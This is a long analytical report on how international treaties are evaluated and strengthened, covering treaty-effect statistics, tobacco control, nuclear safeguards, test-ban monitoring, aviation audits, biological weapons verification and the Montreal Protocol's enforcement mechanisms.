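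Researchers can adjust for differences they can observe, such as wealth or democracy, but they seldom have data on what a government privately intended. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how much this matters. Using 94 statistical models from 16 studies, they examined whether GATT or WTO membership appeared to affect outcomes that have little or no theoretical connection with it. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" on 34 per cent of these outcomes, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance at the usual threshold. Membership in the convention on trade in endangered species, a treaty with little impact, produced significant results at similarly high rates.

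The article by Chaudoin and colleagues came out six years before the 2022 meta-analysis, but its warning applies directly to that work. Poirier and Hoffman report that, among the studies of social and civil liberties outcomes, two of the largest beneficial effects were the GATT's apparent success in reducing child labour and in easing migration to new member countries. Trade might reduce child labour by raising incomes, but these are also the kind of results that Chaudoin and colleagues warn about. When most of the studies share a bias, averaging them makes the result look more precise without removing the bias.

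Selection usually makes treaties look more effective than they are, which would make the poor results outside trade more worrying. But it can make them look less effective if governments join because their problems are getting worse, just as people who visit a doctor are sicker on average than people who don't. Evidence of selection also doesn't prove that treaties are useless. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to a study by von Stein that stressed selection, points out that a treaty can attract states that already agree with it and still restrain them afterwards. In the coal example, this is the case where members would have cut 15 per cent without the treaty but cut 20 per cent with it.

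### One treaty at a time: tobacco

Researchers can compare a treaty's members with their own past instead of with non-members. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) did this for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which was adopted in 2003 and now has 181 parties. They collected cigarette consumption figures for 1970 to 2015 from 71 countries, which account for over 95 per cent of the world total.

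Global consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a further fall after 2003 would not by itself show that the treaty worked. The first method, an interrupted time series, therefore tests whether the yearly change in consumption shifted after 2003. If smoking had been falling by 20 cigarettes per adult each year, for example, a treaty that worked might make it fall by 30. The second method uses data from before 2003 to estimate how consumption in each country varies with its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development. It then forecasts consumption after 2003, assuming those relationships stayed the same, and compares the forecast with actual consumption.

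The researchers found no significant change in the global trend with either method. The result held when they moved the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year in which the treaty became binding on each country. But annual consumption was more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult below the forecast in high-income and European countries, and more than 500 above it in low- and middle-income countries and in Asia.

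These results are compatible with several national studies, which show that the policies the treaty recommends, such as higher taxes and advertising bans, reduce smoking when governments carry them out fully. The treaty may not have persuaded enough governments to do so. Cigarette companies may also have shifted their efforts from strictly regulated countries to others, in which case some of the gain in rich countries led to more smoking in poorer ones.

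The analysis would miss the treaty's effect if smoking would otherwise have stopped falling around 2003 and the treaty kept it falling at the old rate. It also measures only cigarettes. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* assesses the treaty more favourably, partly because Uruguay relied on it when successfully defending a tobacco control measure before a tribunal. The treaty's parties also adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which came into force in 2018, three years after the cigarette data end. The evaluation therefore tests the original framework and doesn't measure whether the protocol helped.

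### Which agreements grow?

Other studies measure whether treaties gain rules and members, not their effects on outcomes such as smoking or pollution. In 1998, Downs and colleagues found support for sequential construction in the history of the European Union and in twenty environmental agreements. But the European Union is a single case, and twenty agreements are too few to rule out other explanations. Countries that start with a small membership are often neighbours with similar incomes and a shared problem, which makes an agreement easier to deepen however they arrange its membership.

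*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* uses a much larger sample of 647 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015. The researchers counted 48 types of trade provision in the texts, of which 28 restrict trade or related economic activity and 20 encourage trade. They examined how often states amended each agreement and how many new states joined after it came into force, adjusting for the agreement's age and length.

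Each additional type of restrictive provision was associated with about 23 per cent more amendments and 15 per cent more accessions (percentages converted from regression coefficients). Provisions that encourage trade had no clear relationship with either. In a random sample of 183 amendments, about 60 per cent clearly improved environmental governance and another 30 per cent probably did. Only 2 per cent appeared to weaken protection, so amendments are a reasonable but rough sign of strengthening.

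The researchers suggest two reasons. Restrictions can create businesses that profit from stricter rules, such as the makers of substitutes under the ozone treaty. Restrictions can also hurt companies in countries outside the agreement, which then press their governments to join. For instance, members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member states. The ship owners lobbied, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fisheries and joined.

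The tuna case makes the mechanism plausible, but the statistics are only a loose test of it. Only 23 agreements in the dataset regulate imports from non-members, and 32 regulate exports to them. The restrictive category also includes limits on production, consumption or extraction, which may not disadvantage outsiders. A treaty's subject may also explain part of the result. A treaty on hazardous chemicals is likely to restrict trade and will need regular amendment as chemists identify new hazards, even if the trade limits change nobody's interests. The link with amendments remained when the researchers controlled for broad subject areas, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a category such as "pollution" covers very different treaties. The link with accessions became much weaker once they controlled for the number of founding members.

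Restrictive provisions were associated with more amendments only in agreements that had a formal amendment procedure. This fits the finding in *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) that agreements with a collective body and an amendment procedure are more likely to change. The trade study treats such features as conditions that allow change and looks elsewhere for its cause. That seems right, since a procedure gives reformers a way to act but does not create the desire for reform.

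Agreements with more founding members had more amendments, up to a point. This may not contradict the advice to start small, because a large group can pass many modest amendments while a small club makes one demanding change. Compliance and enforcement mechanisms had no significant relationship with amendments or accessions, so the feature that Hoffman and colleagues link to better results does not seem to help an agreement grow. Agreements with funding mechanisms had more accessions but somewhat fewer amendments. The five environmental agreements that deal with weapons attracted new members but were among the least amended. The sample is tiny, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from chemicals and fisheries to security.

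### What hardness costs in members

If hard rules deter states from joining, making a treaty stricter can leave it with fewer members. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, examined this with data on 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000. They recorded each year whether each country had ratified each treaty open to it, which produced more than half a million observations.

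They called a treaty hard if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, provisions for monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The table converts some of their coefficients into changes in the odds that a country ratifies in a given year. Since ratification in any one year is rare, these are nearly the same as changes in the probability.

| Feature | Change in yearly odds of ratification |
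|---|---|
| The treaty is hard | 24% lower |
| The country's constitution requires a legislative supermajority | 32% lower than where no legislative approval is needed |
| The treaty protects a global public good | 42% lower than for a domestic one |
| The treaty offers assistance to developing countries only | 73% higher |

A 24 per cent fall in the yearly chance of ratification has a moderate effect on membership. If each of 150 countries has a 1 per cent chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty, about 27 will have joined after twenty years. If the treaty is hard, about 21 will have joined. Assuming that members are equally important, the hard treaty then achieves more in total if each member does at least 28 per cent more than it would have done under the soft one. That is a modest requirement if hard rules work at all, but it rises steeply if the six missing countries include the largest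 polluters.

The figure for assistance suggests that negotiators may be able to attract the states that hard rules deter. If the estimates are taken at face value, a hard treaty that offers assistance to developing countries is more likely to gain a new member in a given year than a soft treaty that offers none. Selection bias applies here too, because rich countries may offer assistance mainly in treaties that developing countries already want.

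The classification is rather crude. It records whether a treaty contains a number but not how demanding that number is, and it counts the desertification convention as hard and the whaling convention as soft. But Spilker and Koubi got the same result with looser and stricter definitions. They expect the result to apply to human rights treaties too, but less to trade, where states can retaliate directly.

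The study mainly compares treaties that began hard with treaties that began soft. A reformer who starts with a soft treaty and hardens it later deals with governments that have already joined. Those governments might accept a new duty that would have kept them out at the start, because leaving is embarrassing and their companies have adapted. Or they might use their membership to block it. The ratification data cannot show which happens more often.

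### Measuring a step, and measuring a disaster that never came

A direct test of incremental reform would check whether behaviour changed after each stage of a treaty's hardening, much as Hoffman and colleagues checked whether smoking changed after 2003. States accept amendments at different times, so researchers could compare early adopters with states that had not yet accepted, though they would have to account for the keenest states usually accepting first. The studies of growth count amendments but don't measure their effects. The tobacco evaluation does measure an outcome, but it ends before the treaty's main addition took effect.

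Even that design would struggle with the gravest dangers. Smoking and trade can be measured every year, whereas a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may never happen even under bad rules. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and a stronger treaty halves it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for thirty years then rises from 74 to 86 per cent. Thirty years without one are therefore likely with or without the stronger treaty, and are weak evidence that it worked. Researchers have to rely on things they can observe more often, such as stockpile sizes, inspection results and the number of near misses, and much of that evidence can be collected only if states allow it.

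## How has verification been strengthened, and what set the pace?

States often refuse to let others collect that evidence, even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an inspection which proves a state has no forbidden weapons can also show a rival how to attack it. If they are right, verification should get stronger mainly where inspectors can learn what they need without learning much else. The histories of nuclear safeguards, the nuclear test ban, aviation safety audits and the ban on biological weapons allow a rough test of this.

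### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could build a new weapon in secret, and its rival offers concessions if it doesn't. In each period a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. The cheat loses the concessions if the rival detects the programme, and also if the programme succeeds, because the finished weapon soon becomes known. Leaving out discounting, honesty pays as long as

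[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the most the rival can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying to build the weapon.

As an invented example, suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival must be able to detect it at least 39 per cent of the time. If the state can build the weapon faster, with a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, the required detection rate rises to 94 per cent.

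So far this resembles the earlier result that faster detection allows stricter duties. Coe and Vaynman add that too much inspection can also undermine a deal. Inspectors who see more also learn more about air defences, stockpiles or a leader's bodyguards, and at some point the rival would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. Suppose the rival reaches that point once inspections detect more than 70 per cent of secret programmes. A ban on the slow weapon can then work at any detection rate from 39 to 70 per cent, but no level of inspection can support a ban on the fast one.

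If inspection had no upper limit, some level of it would always be enough, however strong the temptation to cheat. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain why states so rarely limit their weapons.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest of their cases. UN inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, and to question the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal such programmes. The office also protected Saddam's life, and the United States was helping his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

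Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war seems too strong, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied with a clean inspection report.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s show that states can verify some arms limits without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and journalists could watch its construction. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because a factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Verifying those limits would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks had fallen dangerously low and that this was acceptable only while other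 countries didn't know.

During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to monitor missile silos, as spies had earlier monitored battleships. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced an agreement in 1972, after satellite surveillance had improved. Mobile missiles were still hard to monitor. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty provided for more limited inspections. At one production plant, for example, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

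These cases make the argument plausible, but it is hard to judge how severe the trade-off was without looking at whether the talks succeeded. The best evidence is what officials wrote before they knew the outcome, as in the Admiralty's case. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic objection that the design of inspections matters only if both sides are open to a deal.

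### Nuclear safeguards before and after 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, at first inspected only particular items, such as a reactor that another country had sold for peaceful use. The buyer could build a second reactor nearby and keep inspectors out of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required states without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. One explanation of the timing, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), is that the superpowers could agree on this treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other.

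The standard "full-scope" inspection agreement of 1971 covered far more material but gave inspectors narrow rights. West Germany and Japan, which had growing nuclear industries, pressed for limits because they worried about commercial secrets. Routine inspectors checked a state's accounts for the material it had declared, mostly at points chosen in advance, and did not search for undeclared material.

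Iraq exploited this, as the American representative explained in a debate reproduced in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996). Before the Gulf War, Iraqi officials had led inspectors past the Tuwaitha complex, where parts of a nuclear weapons programme were under way. Each year the agency reported that it could account for all the material under safeguards, which was strictly correct.

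After inspectors exposed the programme in 1991, the agency's Board, made up of a rotating group of member states, began with the powers it already had. In 1992 it reaffirmed that safeguards must check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, and that the agency may request special inspections, including at undeclared sites. The agency requested one in North Korea in February 1993 but could not secure access. North Korea refused the request and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

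In December 1993 the agency's staff launched a broader reform called Programme 93+2. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the "+2" referred to a deadline two years away, the 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the treaty. In June 1995 the staff divided their proposals into Part 1, measures they believed existing agreements already allowed, and Part 2, measures that needed new consent from each state.

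| Stage | What inspectors could do | What consent it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item safeguards, from about 1960 | Check particular reactors, equipment or fuel | An agreement for each item or group of items |
| Full-scope agreements, from 1971 | Check the accounts for all declared material, mostly at agreed points | One agreement with each state |
| Part 1 measures, from 1995 | Take environmental samples where they already had access, make some routine inspections without notice, use satellite images, ask about closed plants | None beyond the existing agreement |
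| Additional Protocol, from 1997 | Receive declarations on research, mines, manufacturing and exports; enter any building on a nuclear site; take samples elsewhere | A new agreement with each state |

Environmental sampling shows how much the agency could gain from its old powers. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal undeclared work. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, counts sampling and unannounced inspections among the important measures the Board endorsed in 1995 under existing agreements. The agency expected to train about 100 inspectors in sampling by the end of September 1996.

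Even these measures depended on cooperation. The agency sent 59 states and two regional inspection bodies a questionnaire about their systems for tracking nuclear material, asking for answers by the end of February 1996. It had received 17 replies by the end of March and 25 by the end of July. The line between the two parts was also open to dispute. Nearly twenty years later, *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, still argued about what authority the old agreements gave.

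Part 2 met much more resistance, mostly from states with no obvious weapons programme to hide. In the Board's June 1996 debate, Algeria objected that the agency was turning measures for exceptional situations into regular obligations, which the nuclear powers would escape. It wanted the agency to carry out and evaluate Part 1 before anyone discussed Part 2. The African Group, whose joint statement Algeria disowned, supported the reform in general but asked for equal treatment of all states and for regular meetings to look into abuses of the new powers. Canada did not want to report research that involved no nuclear material, since it didn't collect that information. The European Union worried about false alarms and commercial secrets, and Brazil still had serious difficulties with the text.

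Money was a minor obstacle. The staff expected the whole programme to cost $5.3 million in 1997 and $6.5 million in 1998.

Several concessions helped win over the doubters. The draft protocol let a state arrange "managed access", covering or closing off sensitive items as long as inspectors could still resolve their question. The draft would have let inspectors already at a site enter any other building there without notice, but the final text gives the state two hours' notice. The United States offered to apply many of the new measures to its own civilian plants, which partly answered the complaint about double standards. A committee open to all member states began work on the text in July 1996, with 61 states attending, and the Board approved the model protocol in May 1997.

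The pace therefore depended on the kind of consent each step needed. The Board reasserted old powers within about a year of the discoveries in Iraq. New powers took six years to work out, and each state then had to accept them separately. By December 2021, 152 states had signed an Additional Protocol and 138 had brought one into force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The number in force has since risen slowly to a little over 140, while more than 180 states have full-scope agreements. Brazil had still not signed a protocol by 2025.

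One clause lets the Board update the protocol's lists of activities and equipment that states must report, and the new lists bind states that already have a protocol. The European Union had wanted every update to require a new legal agreement with each state, which would have brought back much of the delay.

The trade-off between transparency and security explains only part of this history. It fits the American protocol well, because Washington can exclude any activity of direct national security significance, as *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official analysis of the text, notes. But most of the objections in 1996 concerned fairness, cost, commercial secrets and constitutional limits on official searches. A theory based on fear of attack explains these objections less well, although they slowed the reform for years.

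### Iran after the bombing

Iran is a harder case because plants under inspection were bombed. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and last applied it between 2016 and February 2021. Its full-scope agreement still requires inspections, but Reuters reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

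Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that, as of November 2026, inspectors had no access to Iranian facilities other than the Bushehr power station, which they had visited in September. That same month the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in twenty years. The agency said it could no longer conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons.

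The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb. The agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount from which a state could make one weapon, so the missing stock contains more than ten times that amount. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. It also reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors, who have never seen the plant, were reportedly due there the next day, when the attacks began.

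Iran argues that it cannot allow routine inspections while it is under attack. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the state broadcaster, reports that Tehran called such inspections "materially impracticable". JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes a report, circulated by the IAEA on 13 November, in which Iran says that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He has since suggested gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return.

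Coe and Vaynman used the 2015 agreement with Iran as an example of sensible design. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, which they thought carried little security risk, and avoided military bases, where inspectors might have learned something useful for an attack. The bombing of Natanz and Fordow, the main enrichment plants, makes their view of the risk at centrifuge plants look optimistic. Both had been under inspection for years, but their locations were public and satellites could watch them, so it isn't clear that inspections helped the attackers much. Still, a government that expects more bombing has a reason to refuse inspections and hide what survived, even if it has no plan to build a weapon. From outside, that looks the same as refusing inspections to protect a secret programme.

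### A test-ban network without a treaty in force

Negotiators faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. In the early 1960s seismologists could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake at long range, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By 1963 it was asking for at least seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union, which feared espionage, would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that year covered only tests they could detect from a distance and excluded underground ones, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict.

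Scientists spent much of the next three decades reducing the need for visits. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data. The group had no power to inspect. Governments appointed its members and could limit what data they shared, and for years the Soviet side resisted the routine exchange of full seismic recordings. In the group's first large trial, in 1984, 37 countries sent in short summaries of their stations' measurements over the world weather services' telecommunications network.

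Governments then began to catch up with the science. In 1986 the Soviet Union let a private group of American scientists install seismometers near its test site in Kazakhstan. A second trial in 1991 included full recordings, and a third began in January 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington. Formal negotiations on a complete ban had opened in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996.

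The experts probably saved the negotiators several years, although they did not cause that political change. A tested design already existed when governments became willing to use it. If the experts had waited for a mandate to verify a real treaty, negotiators might have had to settle the technical questions during a brief period of goodwill.

The treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities, and about nine-tenths of them now operate. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydrophones pick up sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and other stations and laboratories test for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, including the first, in 2006, which had a force of less than a kiloton and took place when the network was only partly complete.

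The monitoring stations operate even though the treaty is not in force. Of the 44 states that must ratify it, eight have never done so, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Work has continued because states created a preparatory commission in 1996, which builds and runs the stations with money from the signatories. Members also get data that help with tsunami warnings, so they have a reason to pay even if nobody tests a bomb.

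On-site inspection, the most intrusive part of the arrangement, is still not available. Inspectors can visit the site of a suspected test only after the treaty enters into force, and even then at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must approve. The network has advanced furthest with methods that expose countries least, such as seismometers, which can detect an explosion in another country without anyone entering a military site.

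Good monitoring has not been enough to bring the treaty into force, however. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that the network would catch small or disguised tests. The stations have since improved a great deal, but the Senate has not voted again. This supports Perry World House's point that a technical solution does little for governments that don't want the deal.

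### How aviation audits became compulsory

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state licenses its own pilots and checks its own airlines against common standards. For decades, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standards, had no programme for inspecting the national authorities that applied them.

After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, American regulators began checking for themselves how foreign governments supervised airlines. From 1992 they assessed the aviation authority of every country whose airlines flew to the United States or wanted to. If an authority failed, its country's airlines could not start new services to the United States. The regulators published the results from 1994.

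ICAO responded in the mid-1990s with a milder programme of its own. It assessed a government's oversight only when that government asked, and it kept the findings confidential. The governments with the weakest oversight had little reason to ask, and others could not find out which ones they were. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended regular, compulsory audits, and ICAO's assembly agreed in 1998. The first audits began in January 1999.

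Auditors initially checked only three of the convention's eighteen technical annexes, those on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. From 2005 they covered almost all the annexes that concern safety. Many governments disliked the idea of publishing the results, since a bad report can damage tourism and a national airline. After several fatal crashes in 2004 and 2005, and while the European Union was preparing its own list of banned airlines, the aviation chiefs agreed in 2006 that states should allow publication by March 2008.

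| | Before 1999 | From 1999 | After 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faced an audit | States that asked for one | All member states | All member states |
| What it covered | Basic safety oversight | Three annexes | Nearly all safety annexes |
| Who could see the results | The state itself | Other governments, in summary | The public, with the state's consent |

Stronger verification depended on pressure from outside ICAO as much as on learning inside it. Governments had a choice between an audit by a common body and judgement by the United States or the European Union, and the common audit looked fairer. The voluntary stage may still have helped, because it let ICAO develop its methods and train auditors before it had to examine every state, though it is difficult to say how much time this saved.

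The audits also posed little risk to national security. An auditor who reads maintenance rules and interviews licensing officials learns almost nothing about a country's air defences. The main risks of openness are embarrassment and lost business, which governments can limit by fixing the problems found. Aviation therefore offers only weak support for gradual tightening in arms control, where repairs may not remove the danger that disclosure created. The audits also measure how well a state supervises its airlines, so a good score doesn't prove that its aircraft are safe.

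### The biological weapons ban that has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no means of checking compliance. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining. In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992.

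Members tried to strengthen the treaty in small steps. From 1987 they exchanged yearly reports on high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but many states never sent any. In 1992 and 1993 a group of experts examined 21 possible ways of checking compliance and concluded that no single measure would be enough, though some combinations could be useful. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the draft provided for compulsory declarations, routine visits to declared facilities, investigations of suspected breaches and a new organisation to carry them out.

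In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and the whole approach behind it. American officials argued that it would catch few cheats while putting military and commercial secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they were claiming that inspections strict enough to be useful would be too revealing to accept. The negotiations collapsed. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn, but the American position did not change.

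There are good technical reasons for such pessimism. A small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria with equipment that also makes vaccines, and it can clean up quickly. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that cooperation becomes especially difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both run through the wider economy. Inspectors then have to look closely at many places, and each visit risks revealing valuable information. UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the draft protocol offered, yet Iraq concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995.

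But governments could reasonably disagree with the American judgement. European governments with large pharmaceutical industries supported the protocol, so they evidently thought they could protect their secrets. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has routine inspections and lets a member demand a visit at short notice, although it too covers a civilian industry with secrets to protect. Inspection is more useful for chemical weapons, though, because they usually require larger quantities and leave clearer traces than biological ones. Politics also mattered, since the Bush administration was sceptical of several other treaties in 2001.

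After 2001, members held yearly meetings where they could discuss issues but not negotiate. In December 2022 they created a working group to propose ways of strengthening the treaty, with compliance and verification back on the agenda. By December 2024 the group was close to agreeing on two new bodies, one to review scientific advances and the other to organise technical cooperation. Neither would have carried out inspections, and the session ended without consensus. The group's mandate can run until the next review conference, due by 2027. In late 2026 the convention still had no inspection system.

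Because these decisions require consensus, a single government can delay even an advisory committee. For the test ban, scientists could improve instruments such as seismometers for twenty years without asking anyone to accept inspections, but no comparable instrument can detect a forbidden biological laboratory from another continent.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) suggests that companies selling made-to-order DNA could check each sequence and customer, and that large economies could refuse market access or public funding to suppliers that don't. Members could also declare at a review conference that the existing ban covers synthetic biology, without reopening the treaty. Auditing a company's orders would reveal much less about a country's defences than a visit to a military laboratory, but it would also do less to restrain a government that makes its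 own DNA. Desktop machines are making it easier for others to do the same.

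## How have treaties gained enforcement that works?

Detecting violations does not deter them unless violators face a penalty, and most treaties give their members no agreed way to impose one. The agreements on the ozone layer and on oil pollution from ships are exceptions. Their initial rules had little effect, but both agreements later added consequences that governments and companies took seriously.

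### From shared research to a ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are long-lived gases that manufacturers once used in fridges, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would rise into the stratosphere, break apart in the sunlight there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

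The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required its parties to cooperate on research and exchange data, but it didn't limit any chemical. The first limits came in the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later. The table shows the largest steps. Its deadlines are those for developed countries, except in the last row. Developing countries had more time, and ended CFC production in 2010.

| Meeting | Main change |
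|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve the use of five CFCs by 1999; freeze three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000; add two solvents to the list; create a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Bring the end of CFCs forward to 1996; add HCFCs, which had begun to replace CFCs, and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 80 to 85 per cent, by dates from 2036 to 2047 depending on the country |

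HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many products, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, explains in *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) that HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, largely because the protocol itself had removed the alternatives. To justify covering HFCs, the parties cited the Vienna Convention, which also mentions changes in climate that affect the ozone layer.

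### Tightening limits without new signatures

Adding a chemical to the *1987 Montreal Protocol* takes an amendment, which each government must ratify. For chemicals already on the list, the parties can use a faster procedure under Article 2(9), called an adjustment.

At least every four years, expert panels review the science and the available technology. Any party can then propose a tighter limit or an earlier deadline, which the secretariat sends to the others at least six months before a meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as that majority includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. Six months after the depositary announces the result, the change binds every party, including any that voted against it.

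A party that objects must either accept the new limit or leave the treaty. Few environmental treaties let a majority bind every party. Governments probably accepted the procedure because it applies only to chemicals they had already agreed to control. The parties have never needed a vote, but the possibility of one weakens a lone objector's position as they seek consensus.

The adjustment procedure is much faster than amendment. At the London meeting, the parties agreed the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) on 29 June, and the new limits took effect on 7 March 1991. The amendment from the same meeting needed twenty ratifications, which took until August 1992, and it then bound only the states that had ratified it. The Kigali Amendment also needed ratification because it added a new family of gases. It entered into force in 2019, but by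 the tenth anniversary of its adoption, 23 of the protocol's 198 parties had still not ratified it. Laurens considers the parties' ability to amend the protocol in response to new science instrumental to its success, and the adjustment rule let them act on some of that science much sooner.

### What outsiders lost

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules deal with states that refuse to join. From 1990 parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting to them. The parties later extended the import ban to products that contain these chemicals, such as fridges and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could avoid the ban by showing that it already obeyed the limits. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, cut its use to avoid the ban.

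In the ten-country example of free riding, a country gained 31.5 by leaving the full agreement. Suppose each pair of countries also trades, which is worth 4 a year to each side, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. A country that leaves the full agreement now loses 36 in trade with the other nine, more than the 31.5 it gains, so it stays.

The same ban would ruin a small club. If only three countries are members, a fourth that joins gains three trading partners and loses six. With these numbers, joining pays only once seven of the ten countries are already in. The drafters of the protocol dealt with this by delaying its start until at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified. (The example makes the ban look stronger than it was, since the real one covered only certain chemicals and the products that contained them.)

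The Kigali Amendment bans trade in HFCs with states that have not ratified it, but the ban doesn't begin until 2033. Until then, the 23 states that have not ratified lose little by waiting.

### Paying poorer countries to comply

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to use many more as their people bought fridges. Under a trade ban alone, they would have had to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, and both then joined.

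The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a fridge factory must spend $2 million to change its coolant and then saves $500,000 in running costs, the fund pays $1.5 million. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the committee that approves the spending. The World Meteorological Organization's page *Expanding the Watch* lists the World Bank and three UN agencies among the bodies that carry out the projects.

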